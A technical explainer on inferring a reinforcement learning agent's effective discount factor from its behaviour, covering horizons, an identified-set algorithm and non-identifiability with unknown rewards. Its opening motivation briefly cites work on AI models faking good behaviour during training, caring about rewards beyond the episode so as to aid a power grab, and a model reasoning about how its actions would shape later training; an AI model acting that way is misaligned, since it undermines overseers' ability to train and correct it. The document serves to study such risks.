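# Estimating a reinforcement learning agent's effective discount factor from its trajectories

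## Discount factors, horizons and what an observer can see

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most training setups count later rewards for less than earlier ones, using a single number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor, or gamma. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by gamma. With gamma at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

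The developer sets the discount factor, gamma, before training, but the trained agent may behave as if it had a shorter or longer horizon than gamma implies. An observer who sees only the agent's behavior has to infer the discount factor that would explain its choices.

One reason to estimate an agent's discount factor is AI safety. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, uses "episode" to mean the stretch of time over which training directly pressures a model to optimize, and much of its concern is with models whose goals extend past that stretch. Suppose no AI could seize power for at least six months. A model that cares only about reward within a shorter episode has no incentive to help with such an attempt, while a model that cares about later rewards might. There is some recent evidence that models do think past the episode. *GLM-5.3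 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would affect later training. That evidence comes from the model's written reasoning, but choices between sooner and later rewards can provide evidence even for agents that write nothing down. Knowing an agent's discount factor also helps to predict what it will do in an environment where nobody has observed it yet, as *What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi) points out.

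### The formal setting

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of moving to state s' after action a in state s, a reward function r(s,a), and the discount factor. A policy, pi(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

An agent that follows its policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, s0, a0, s1, a1 and so on. Textbooks tend to include the rewards too, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. An outside observer often sees only the states and actions, and the missing rewards cause much of the difficulty in estimating the agent's discount factor.

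The discounted return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards after discounting:

G = r0 + gamma r1 + gamma^2 r2 + ...

The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps to its policy. The Q-function does the same for a state and a first action:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + gamma × [sum over s' of P(s'|s,a) V(s')]

An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q in every state. Gamma affects Q only through future rewards, either as the multiplier on V or within V itself. So an observer learns about gamma only from choices where future rewards could change which action is best. If one action is better both now and later, it is optimal under every discount factor.

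Trained agents are seldom perfectly consistent, so much of the literature works with a soft-optimal policy instead, in which better actions are likelier but not certain:

pi(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/alpha) / [sum over actions b of exp(Q(s,b)/alpha)]

Alpha is the temperature. As it falls toward zero, the policy approaches the optimal one, and as it grows, the agent gets closer to choosing at random. (The V inside Q also changes, to alpha log[sum over b of exp(Q(s,b)/alpha)], a smoothed version of the maximum.) Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economics and machine learning arrived at the same choice probabilities from different assumptions. Economists assume that the agent always picks what is best for it, but that the observer can't see part of its reward, so its choices look random from outside. Machine learning researchers assume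 that the agent has a direct preference for randomizing.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The discount weights 1, gamma, gamma^2 and so on add up to 1/(1 - gamma). This sum is the effective horizon, the usual rule of thumb for how many steps ahead rewards still matter, but rewards beyond it also count. At gamma = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away has 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one, and rewards at least that far away carry 37 percent of the total weight.

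Some authors prefer a half-life, the number of steps after which a reward counts half as much, which is log(1/2)/log(gamma). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a more general measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction epsilon of the total discount weight. For a constant gamma, this is log(epsilon)/log(gamma), rounded up, and setting epsilon to one half gives the half-life.

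| gamma | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

Small differences near 1 matter a great deal, then, and an estimate of "somewhere above 0.9" leaves almost everything open.

Both formulas are in use, sometimes for the same system. For the agent it was training to play the team video game Dota 2, OpenAI (2018) gave half-lives of 46 seconds for a gamma of 0.998 and five minutes for 0.9997. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019), a later paper on the same project, multiplied 1/(1 - gamma) by the 0.133 seconds that one decision step lasts, which gives about 67 seconds for 0.998. Anyone comparing published horizons has to check the formula, and also the length of a step, because gamma has no units of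 time.

### One choice gives one inequality

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or walk ten steps to a reward of 2. Either way the task then ends, and once the agent sets out it cannot turn back. Walking is worth 2 gamma^10. An optimal agent therefore walks when 2 gamma^10 exceeds 1, which happens when gamma exceeds about 0.933. (That is the gamma with a half-life of exactly ten steps, as it should be when the later reward is twice the size.)

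If the agent walks, the observer learns only that gamma is above 0.933. The choice is equally consistent with a gamma of 0.94, which has an effective horizon of about 17 steps, and a gamma of 0.9999, which has one of 10,000 steps. Watching the agent at the same fork again doesn't narrow the range, because an optimal agent with either gamma walks every time.

Observing the agent at a different fork does narrow the estimate of gamma. If the reward at the end of the walk is 1.5 instead of 2, the threshold rises to about 0.960, so an agent that walks for 2 but not for 1.5 has a gamma between 0.933 and 0.960.

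The discount factors consistent with a choice need not form a single interval, though. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, while the right branch gives 0, then 50, then -50. The right branch is worth 50 gamma - 50 gamma^2, which is more than 10 only for gamma between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent that goes left could have a gamma of 0.1, which discounts the 50 too heavily, or 0.99, at which the later loss nearly cancels the 50.

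### What the discount factor is not

The nominal discount factor is the gamma in the training configuration. It may change during training, as when OpenAI raised it from 0.998 to 0.9997 within a single Dota 2 run. The effective discount factor is the gamma, or the set of gammas, under which the agent's observed behaviour is optimal or most likely, given a stated reward function and a stated model of how the agent chooses actions. Several features of training can make the two differ, so the configuration file may not give the effective discount factor.

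Episode length, the number of steps before the environment ends or resets, is another separate quantity. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decision steps. Berner and colleagues trained one agent with a gamma of 0.9993, which they give as a horizon of 180 seconds. At the start of a game, that gamma multiplies a reward at the very end by less than a millionth. The agent could still learn to play whole games well, in part because its reward function also gave rewards during the game for things like collecting resources. Competent behaviour over a long episode is therefore weak evidence of a high discount factor.

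Planning depth is the number of steps an agent looks ahead before it ignores the future. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore give a small example in *Reinforcement Learning* of how this differs from discounting. From the start state, one action leads quickly to a steady reward of 2 per step, a second takes longer to reach a steady 10, and a third takes one step longer than the second to reach a steady 11. An agent that adds up rewards over five steps calculates totals of 6, 0 and 0, so it takes the first action. An agent with gamma = 0.9 calculates discounted totals of 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so it takes the second.

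An agent with gamma = 0.2 also takes the first action, so an observer who sees that action once can't tell a short planning depth from a low discount factor. Changing the size of the rewards can separate them. In the walking example, an agent that looks fewer than ten steps ahead takes the 1 whether the distant reward is 2 or 2,000, because its planning never reaches that reward. An agent with gamma = 0.9 also takes the 1 when the distant reward is 2, but it starts walking once the distant reward passes about 2.9.

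The literature uses none of these terms consistently. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, use "planning horizon" for what the discount factor encodes. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "effective discount factor" for the one in the observer's own learning algorithm, which they recommend setting below the demonstrator's true value when data are scarce. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines the effective horizon as a property of an environment and uses it in a bound on how much experience an algorithm needs to learn there.

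### An estimate is relative to its assumptions

The effective discount factor is defined relative to a reward function and a model of choice, and changing either can change its value.

The threshold of 0.933 assumes that the agent values the far reward at 2. If training has left it valuing that reward at 3, it walks at any gamma above about 0.896, and an observer who still assumes 2 can overestimate its patience. The same problem arises in real systems. OpenAI noticed that its Dota 2 agent would give up gold in the short term to win control of the map, and took this as support for the belief that the agent was optimizing over a long horizon. That is reasonable if the agent wants map control for what it brings later, but the same play would require less patience if the agent had come to value taking the enemy's towers for its own sake.

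The model of choice matters just as much. Suppose the agent at the fork is soft-optimal and walks 60 percent of the time. The formula for the soft-optimal policy ties the odds of the two actions to the difference in their Q-values:

alpha log(0.6/0.4) = 2 gamma^10 - 1

An observer who knows that alpha is 0.5 can solve this for gamma and gets 0.950, an effective horizon of 20 steps. If alpha is 1, the same 60 percent gives a gamma of 0.965 and a horizon of 29 steps. If the observer doesn't know alpha, every gamma above 0.933 again fits the behaviour, each with its own temperature.

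### What the observer gets to see

Noise in the agent's choices helps an observer estimate its discount factor. A perfectly optimal agent's choices show only which side of a threshold its discount factor is on, while a soft-optimal agent's choices also show how strongly it prefers one action to the other. If the reward and temperature are known, the strength of that preference can narrow the discount factor to a single value.

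It does require knowing the action probabilities. Someone with access to the agent's neural network can often read them off, but someone with only a few trajectories has to estimate them from samples. An agent that walks in six of ten tries appears to walk 60 percent of the time, but an agent that really walks 40 percent of the time produces six or more walks in ten about one time in six, and for that agent gamma is below 0.933. Trajectories also cover only the states the agent visited, whereas a full policy includes its choice in every state, including forks it never reaches in normal operation. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues assume a full policy and known rewards. Xu and colleagues assume a limited set of state-action pairs from an optimal policy, with both the reward and the discount factor unknown.

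Xu and colleagues study a problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Most work in IRL treats the discount factor as known, and Rawat and Rust report that economists often do the same when they estimate people's preferences from their choices. Yao and colleagues object that it is unknown in most applications. Even when the discount factor is known, the reward is hard to identify. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) restate an observation from the 1990s that perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward behind it.

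More data can't close a gap of that kind. Econometricians therefore separate two questions: how precisely a sample measures the behaviour, and what an observer could infer from the behaviour if they knew it exactly. The second question concerns the identified set, which here is all the discount factors that would produce exactly the observed behaviour under the assumptions made. The discount factor is identified when that set contains only one value. For an optimal agent that walks to the reward of 2, the set runs from 0.933 up to 1. If the observer does not know how much the agent values the far reward, the set widens to every gamma above zero, because for each gamma some reward is large enough to be worth ten steps.

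## Known rewards: finding the range of discount factors that fits a policy

In the easiest case, the agent is exactly optimal for some discount factor, and the observer knows its rewards and its environment's transition probabilities, and has seen which action it takes in every state. The observer can then compute the identified set exactly. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues published an algorithm for this in 2024 that uses a theorem from 1966. Even here, the set is usually a range of discount factors, and for a patient agent the range often extends up to 1.

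### Testing one discount factor

It helps to start with a simpler question: could this agent have a gamma of 0.9? Write q_a for the expected immediate rewards of action a, with one entry per state, and P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under a. Let q_pi and P_pi be the same things for the actions that the observed policy pi takes. The value v of following pi forever satisfies

v = q_pi + gamma P_pi v, so v = (I - gamma P_pi)^-1 q_pi

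where I is the identity matrix. The observer knows everything on the right-hand side and can calculate v.

Now let the agent take some other action a once and then go back to pi. That is worth q_a + gamma P_a v. If pi is optimal, this never beats v, in any state or for any action. Rearranging and substituting for v gives the test that Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use:

(I - gamma P_a)(I - gamma P_pi)^-1 q_pi ≥ q_a for every action a

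Checking single deviations is enough, even though an agent could also change its actions in many states at once. If one deviation never helps from any state, a second one after it doesn't help either, and following a completely different policy means deviating at every step. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this, showing that a policy can be proved optimal by comparing it only with the policies that differ from it in one state.

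### From one discount factor to all of them

Running the test only at 0.01, 0.02 and so on can miss a narrow range that falls between two grid points. Rewriting the test as polynomial inequalities in gamma avoids this problem. Every entry of (I - gamma P_pi)^-1 is a ratio of two polynomials in gamma, and all the entries share a denominator, the determinant of I - gamma P_pi. That determinant is positive for 0 ≤ gamma < 1, so multiplying by it doesn't flip any inequality. The test then requires a set of polynomials to be at least zero, one for each state and each action that the agent did not take there.

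A polynomial changes sign only at its roots, so the roots cut the interval from 0 to 1 into finitely many pieces, and within each piece the policy is either optimal everywhere or optimal nowhere. For the agent that walks ten steps to a reward of 2, the only polynomial that matters is 2 gamma^10 - 1, with its root at 0.933. In general there can be more roots. Allamigeon and colleagues rewrite the polynomials in terms of an interest rate, (1 - gamma)/gamma, and show that their degree is at most N - 1 in an environment with N states, so each untaken action adds at most N - 1 thresholds.

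In *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* (1966), Smallwood studied the opposite question of how the best policy depends on the discount factor, for planners who don't know theirs precisely. As Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues state the theorem, the interval from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many ranges, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it, and the policies of neighbouring ranges differ in only one state. The boundary between two ranges is an indifference point, where both policies have the same value in every state.

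The number of ranges is finite by a standard argument, given in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026). Values are ratios of polynomials in gamma, so any two policies can swap rank only finitely often, and the search for an optimal policy needs to cover only a finite set of policies. Intuitively, the optimal policy changes in one state at a time because, as gamma rises, the first inequality to fail belongs to one state. Two states can reach their thresholds at the same gamma, for instance if the environment contains two copies of the same fork. The theorem then includes a range of zero length in which only one of the two has switched.

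Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, used the idea to track how the best policy changes with gamma. At gamma = 0, the best policy takes the largest immediate reward in each state. Their method raises gamma until an inequality fails, switches the action responsible, and repeats until gamma reaches 1. They applied it to a standard textbook taxicab problem with three states and two actions in each. The best policy takes action 1 in every state until gamma reaches 0.14, when it switches to action 2 in state 2. It makes the same switch in state 3 at 0.52 and in state 1 at 0.79.

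Only four of the eight possible policies in the taxicab problem are optimal for some discount factor. If an agent follows one of the other four, no discount factor fits its policy, and an observer can conclude that the agent is not optimal for those rewards.

### The algorithm

The sweep computes every optimal policy. An observer who has already seen the policy needs only the ranges that belong to it, and the algorithm of Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues looks for those directly:

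1. List the neighbours of the observed policy, meaning all policies that differ from it in one state. With N states and M actions there are N(M - 1) of them.
2. For each neighbour, find the discount factors at which the two policies are equally good. These are the roots of Δq + gamma ΔP v = 0, where Δq is the difference in immediate reward in the one state where they differ, and ΔP is the difference in transition probabilities there.
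3. Run the optimality test at each root, and keep the roots where the observed policy passes.
4. Add 0 to the roots that remain and sort them.
5. Test the midpoint between each pair of consecutive points. If the policy passes, the whole stretch between them belongs to the identified set.
6. Test the midpoint between the largest point and 1. If the policy passes, everything from that point up to 1 belongs to the set.

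Looking at neighbours is enough because the equation in step 2 is one row of the optimality test with an equals sign in place of the inequality.

Step 2 can produce on the order of N^2 M roots, and testing each one takes on the order of N^3 + N^2 M operations, mostly to calculate v. The total is on the order of N^5 M + N^4 M^2, plus the operations needed to find the roots. (The paper gives the second term as N^3 M^2, but multiplying its counts gives N^4 M^2.) For 100 states and 10 actions, this is roughly 10^11 operations in the worst case, which is manageable, whereas checking every policy individually would mean checking 10^100 policies.

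Software can usually only find an interval that contains a root. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues show that if the software locates each root to within delta, and the indifference points are at least 2 delta apart, the answer still contains each true range except possibly for a strip of width delta at either end.

### A four-state example

The paper works through an environment with four states and two actions:

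| State | Reward, action 0 | Chances of moving to states 0, 1, 2, 3 | Reward, action 1 | Chances of moving to states 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 3 | 1/16, 3/8, 3/16, 3/8 |
| 1 | 20 | 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 | 15 | 1/16, 7/16, 1/16, 7/16 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 40 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 |

State 3 is the best state to reach because action 1 gives a reward of 40 there. In states 0 and 1, action 1 reduces the agent's immediate reward by 5 but makes it more likely to reach state 3. In states 2 and 3, action 1 gives more immediate reward and better prospects for future reward, so every optimal agent takes it.

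Write a policy as its actions in states 0 to 3. An agent with gamma = 0 follows [0,0,1,1]. As gamma rises, the choice in state 1 is the first to change. The gain from switching to action 1 there is

-5 + gamma × (7/16) × (v1 - v0 + v3 - v2)

where v0 to v3 are the values of the four states. States 2 and 3 have the same transition probabilities under action 1 and differ only in their rewards, so v3 - v2 is 36 whatever gamma is. Solving for v1 - v0 and setting the gain to zero leaves 13 gamma^2 - 84 gamma + 20 = 0, which has one root below 1, at 0.248. The same calculation for state 0, starting from [0,1,1,1], gives a cubic with a root at 0.456.

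| Discount factor | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.248 | [0,0,1,1] |
| 0.248 to 0.456 | [0,1,1,1] |
| 0.456 up to 1 | [1,1,1,1] |

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues report the switches at 0.38 and 0.91 instead, but these numbers don't follow from the rewards and probabilities they print. For small gamma, v1 is larger than v0, so the last bracket in the formula is more than 36 and the gain is more than -5 + 15.75 gamma. The agent must therefore switch in state 1 before gamma reaches 0.32. The table of rewards or probabilities may contain a misprint. The paper's text also gives the middle policy as [0,1,0,1], which can't be right either, because it differs from each of its neighbours in two states and the paper's own calculation uses [0,1,1,1].

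This doesn't affect the method, but it changes what an observer would conclude in this environment. An agent that follows [1,1,1,1] has an effective horizon of at least 11 steps under the published threshold, but its horizon could be under 2 steps with the recomputed threshold.

### Policies that fit several separate ranges

Each policy in the four-state example fits a single range of discount factors, but a policy can also fit two separate ranges. This happens in the fork from Samiei and colleagues, which has a reward of 10 on one branch and rewards of 0, 50 and -50 on the other. For an agent that takes the 10, the algorithm finds indifference points at 0.276 and 0.724, then tests the midpoints 0.138, 0.5 and 0.862. The other branch is worth about 6, 12.5 and 6 at these midpoints, so taking the 10 is optimal at 0.138 and 0.862 but not at 0.5. The identified set is therefore all discount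 factors below 0.276 or above 0.724. Using the centre, 0.5, as a single estimate would give a value that the behaviour rules out.

The set can have any number of pieces. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, show how to build an environment with only two policies in which the optimal policy switches at any chosen discount factors. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the other leads through a series of rewards. The value of that series is a polynomial in gamma, and they choose the rewards so that it crosses 1 at each of the chosen discount factors.

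An observer can often tell in advance whether a fork will cause this problem. If each branch leads to a fixed series of rewards, the observer can subtract one series from the other, step by step, and count how many times the differences change sign. By Descartes' rule of signs, the fork has at most that many thresholds. If one branch gives less reward at first and more later, the differences change sign once, so there is at most one threshold. In the fork above, the differences are -10, 50 and -50, which change sign twice.

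Another example from Grand-Clément and Petrik shows a small gap in the algorithm. An agent chooses between 1 now, a delayed 6 followed by -8, and a delayed 8/3 followed by -16/9. The last option is worth exactly 1 at gamma = 0.75 and less than 1 at every other gamma, so an agent that takes it must have a gamma of 0.75. The algorithm finds this point in step 3 but then tests only midpoints, so it returns nothing. Testing the points from step 3 as well would fix this, though such an exact tie is unlikely in practice.

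### Patient agents give only a lower bound

If there are finitely many ranges, the last one extends up to 1. The policy that is optimal there is called Blackwell-optimal, which means it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. The term comes from David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has at least one such policy.

An observer who sees such a policy can't put an upper limit on the agent's patience. In the four-state example, agents with gamma = 0.5 and gamma = 0.9999 behave identically. An agent that doesn't discount at all may behave the same way, because Blackwell-optimal policies also maximise the long-run average reward per step. Sometimes the observer can't set a lower limit either. Taking the 10 at the fork is Blackwell-optimal, but an agent with gamma = 0 would also take it.

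How informative the lower bound is depends on where the environment has its last threshold. Allamigeon and colleagues construct environments where this threshold is extremely close to 1. In one of them, which has ten states, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that gives an immediate reward of −1. If nine coin flips in a row then come up heads, it reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, but the first tails sends it back to the start. The gamble is worth taking only if gamma is above about 0.998, an effective horizon of about 520 steps. Every extra flip roughly doubles that horizon. A small environment can therefore be used to test for very long horizons if its large rewards are remote or unlikely enough.

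### Agents that are only nearly optimal

A single mistake can empty the identified set as defined so far. No discount factor fits an agent that follows [1,1,1,1] except for taking action 0 in state 2, even though this mistake reduces its return only slightly. Trained agents do make such mistakes, for instance because of errors in their learned values.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues therefore also look for discount factors at which the policy is only close to optimal. For a tolerance epsilon, the policy has to achieve at least a fraction 1 - epsilon of the optimal value in every state. Checking this takes more computation than checking exact optimality. The observer has to find all the optimal policies and the ranges of discount factors where they are optimal, then compare the observed policy with the optimal one in each range. Because the two policies may differ in many states, the comparison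 involves polynomials of degree up to 2N.

In the paper's example, allowing a 10 percent loss widens the range for [1,1,1,1] from [0.91, 1) to [0.09, 1), which rules out almost nothing. Recalculating with the printed rewards again gives a different result, with the range widening only from [0.456, 1) to about [0.34, 1). At gamma = 0.09, an agent that starts in state 0 and follows [1,1,1,1] gets only about 54 percent of the optimal value, far below the 90 percent required. Allowing the loss weakens the estimate in this environment, but much less than the paper's range implies.

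A more basic problem with a percentage tolerance is that it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 100 to every reward in the example doesn't change the optimal policies, but it adds 100/(1 - gamma) to every value. Ten percent of the total is then more than the agent could lose by following [1,1,1,1], so that policy passes at every discount factor. Measuring the loss against the gap in value between the best and worst policies would probably be better, because that gap doesn't change when every reward goes up by the same amount.

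### Using several environments

Watching the same agent in different environments is a more promising way to narrow the range, much as a second fork narrowed it for the walking agent.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated this with an agent whose gamma was 0.9. The rewards and transition probabilities varied over 20 stages, and the agent followed an optimal policy at each stage. The observer computed the range for each policy and kept the overlap. They did this for four sizes of environment:

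| States | Actions | Range after 20 stages | Effective horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 to 0.90 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 7.7 to 10 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.87 to 0.91 | 7.7 to 11 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 to 0.90 | 10 |

These estimates are tight, even though the observer did nothing to make the environments informative. The paper shows only one run for each size, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance. The simulated agent was also built to satisfy every assumption. A gamma of 0.9 is fairly easy to estimate, and the method would probably do worse with an agent whose gamma is 0.999. If an agent can get from any state to any other within a few steps, as is common in randomly generated environments, most of the thresholds will lie at short horizons.

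An observer who can design the environments can narrow the range much further. A choice between a reward of 1 now and 1/x one step later has its threshold at gamma = x. If the observer sets each new threshold at the midpoint of the remaining range, each choice halves that range, and 20 choices reduce it to about a millionth of the full interval.

Both approaches assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment, with the same gamma. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues assume that the agent learns faster than its environment changes. An agent that has stopped learning may simply act badly in an environment it wasn't trained for, and an observer could mistake this for impatience. Sometimes the ranges won't overlap, and the observer will then know that one of the assumptions is false.

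### When trajectories miss some states

Trajectories rarely cover every state, and Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues leave incomplete policies to future work. Incomplete policies are difficult to handle because v depends on what the agent would do in every state it might reach, including states where it hasn't been observed.

Because the rewards are known, the observer can fill the gaps by assuming that the agent would also act optimally in the states it didn't visit. A discount factor then fits if at least one of its optimal policies agrees with the choices the agent made. The sweep of Hordijk and colleagues lists the optimal policies with their ranges of discount factors. If no policies tie, the observer can keep every range whose policy matches those choices.

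The result always contains the range that the full policy would have given, and it can be much wider. In the four-state example, an agent with gamma = 0.3 has the policy [0,1,1,1], which puts gamma between 0.248 and 0.456. Observing the agent only in state 0 shows that gamma is at most 0.456, and observing it only in state 1 shows that gamma is at least 0.248. Observations from states 2 and 3 don't narrow the range, however many there are, because every optimal agent takes action 1 there.

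The agent's choices also determine which states the observer sees. An agent that takes a small reward at the first fork and ends the episode never reaches the later forks, where its choices might have shown how impatient it is. Starting the agent at the later forks would help, if the observer has enough control over the environment.

The sweep takes a lot of computation as environments grow. Hordijk and colleagues mention a car-replacement problem with 40 states, for which their method must track 32,000 entries, each a polynomial of degree 40. In larger environments, it is more practical to solve for the optimal policy at a grid of discount factors and keep the discount factors whose policies match the trajectories, though this can miss a narrow range between two grid points.

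## Unknown rewards: why one policy can fit every discount factor

The polynomial method works only if the observer knows the agent's rewards. An observer who knows nothing about the rewards can't learn anything about gamma from behaviour in a single environment, even with the complete policy and the exact transition probabilities. For every gamma from 0 up to (but not including) 1, it is easy to write down a reward function that makes the observed policy soft-optimal.

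### The proof

Suppose an agent follows a policy pi that gives every action a positive probability in every state. Pick any gamma below 1, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then define the reward

r(s,a) = alpha log pi(a|s) + v(s) - gamma E[v(s')]

where E[v(s')] is the average of v over the states that might follow action a in state s. An agent with this reward and this gamma follows exactly pi, and v is its value function.

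To check this, guess that V = v and calculate Q:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + gamma E[v(s')] = alpha log pi(a|s) + v(s)

The two terms containing gamma cancel, leaving Q(s,a) = alpha log pi(a|s) + v(s). Dividing Q by alpha and exponentiating gives pi(a|s) × exp(v(s)/alpha). The second factor is the same for every action and the probabilities pi(a|s) sum to 1, so the formula for a soft-optimal policy gives back pi(a|s). The smoothed maximum, alpha log[sum over a of exp(Q(s,a)/alpha)], equals v(s), so the guess was consistent.

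The reward allows only one value function, so the agent can't behave differently under the same reward. Suppose there were two value functions, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. Both use the same immediate rewards and multiply future value by gamma, so their Q-values differ by at most gamma d. A smoothed maximum can't change by more than the largest change in its inputs, so the two value functions also differ by at most gamma d. So d ≤ gamma d, and since gamma is below 1, d must be zero.

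This is the first theorem of Cao and colleagues, who handle the last step with a different inequality. When v is zero everywhere, the reward is just alpha log pi(a|s), which doesn't contain gamma, so this one reward function makes pi soft-optimal at every discount factor. Every state has the same value under this reward, so the agent's choices don't affect its future prospects, and it doesn't matter how heavily it discounts them.

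Every reward that produces pi at a given gamma has the form above, with its own value function as v. Cao and colleagues explain the freedom in choosing v by counting. With N states and M actions, a reward function has NM numbers, but a policy has only N(M - 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves N free numbers, one value for each state. An unknown gamma adds one more. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, reach the same total for the models economists use, where identifying everything takes at least N + 1 further restrictions.

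### Two rooms

Consider an agent that moves between a left room and a right room. At each step it can stay where it is or switch rooms, and both actions always succeed. The agent prefers the right room. It switches 80 percent of the time when on the left and stays 80 percent of the time when on the right. Let alpha be 1.

The table gives four reward functions that produce this policy. The first is log pi. The others set v to 0 in the left room and 1.386/gamma in the right room, where 1.386 is log(0.8/0.2).

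| Room and action | Any gamma | gamma = 0.5 | gamma = 0.9 | gamma = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | -1.609 | -1.609 | -1.609 | -1.609 |
| Left, switch | -0.223 | -1.609 | -1.609 | -1.609 |
| Right, stay | -0.223 | 1.163 | -0.069 | -0.209 |
| Right, switch | -1.609 | 1.163 | -0.069 | -0.209 |

In the column for 0.9, v is 1.540 in the right room. In the left room, the Q-value of staying is therefore -1.609 + 0.9 × 0 = -1.609, and that of switching is -1.609 + 0.9 × 1.540 = -0.223. Exponentiating gives 0.2 and 0.8, as required. In the right room, the Q-values are 1.317 for staying and -0.069 for switching. Their exponentials are 3.733 and 0.933, which are in the required ratio of 4 to 1. These add up to 4.666, whose logarithm is 1.540, so the value of the right room is also correct.

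In the last three columns the reward depends only on the room. Adding 1.609 to every reward doesn't affect behaviour, and the left room then gives 0 per step while the right room gives 2.77, 1.54 or 1.40. So the agent might have an effective horizon of 2 steps and a reward of 2.77 in the right room, or a horizon of 100 steps and a reward about half as large.

The explanations predict different behaviour if the environment changes. Suppose the door out of the left room starts to jam, so switching from there works only half the time. After adapting, the agent with gamma = 0.5 tries the door 70 percent of the time, and the one with gamma = 0.99 tries it 77 percent of the time. An agent with the log pi reward still tries it 80 percent of the time, whatever its gamma. Cao and colleagues give this as a reason to seek the agent's actual reward, not just one that reproduces its behaviour.

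### Policies without randomness

The formula fails for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A simpler reward works for this agent, giving 0 for the observed action and -1 for any other. No reward is positive, so the observed policy's return of zero is the highest possible, and any deviation makes the return negative. The observed policy is therefore the only optimal one at every gamma.

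(Cao and colleagues mention a similar reward, which gives any positive amount for the observed action and 0 for the others. That isn't quite right if the amount varies between states, because a patient agent might take an unobserved action to reach a state with a larger reward. Penalties can vary between states without causing this problem.)

In the taxicab problem, four of the eight policies fit no discount factor when the rewards are known. With unknown rewards, all eight fit every discount factor, so the observer can neither estimate gamma nor detect that the agent isn't optimal.

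### Earlier results in economics

Economists found this problem well before machine learning researchers did. They study "dynamic discrete choice", in which a person or firm repeatedly picks from a short list of options and the researcher sees the choices but not the utilities (the economists' term for rewards). *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) traces the result to two sources. In Lemma 3.3 of a 1994 handbook chapter, the economist John Rust proved that these models are not identified in general. In Proposition 2 of *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) worked out exactly how much information is missing.

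Magnac and Thesmar use a model with two periods and say that the argument extends to any finite number. They assume that the part of the utility the researcher can't see is simply added to the visible part, that these unseen parts are independent from one period to the next given the visible state and the choice, and that people know the true transition probabilities. They then list what the researcher has to supply:

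- the discount factor
- the distribution of the unseen part of the utility
- the current utility of one reference option, and the value of that option in the second period

Once the researcher has fixed these, exactly one set of utilities for the remaining options fits the choices. But any fixed values allow a perfect fit, so the choices provide no evidence about which values are right. One consequence, which Magnac and Thesmar note was already well known, is that every forward-looking model has a static equivalent, with a discount factor of zero, that predicts the same choices. Charles Manski had shown this in 1993. The log pi reward gives one such static equivalent.

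Two common assumptions don't identify the discount factor. The first is that the problem ends at a known date, or that some option ends it. Magnac and Thesmar show that this isn't enough, which matters for reinforcement learning because many training environments have episodes that end. The second is that one action always has a reward of zero. Economists often assume this to remove the freedom in v, and it does, but Abbring and Daljord note that every discount factor still has one set of utilities that fits. In the two-room example, if staying always gives 0, switching from left to right must give 1.386/(1 - gamma), and switching back must give the negative of that. The size of both rewards is 1.39 at gamma = 0 and 13.9 at gamma = 0.9.

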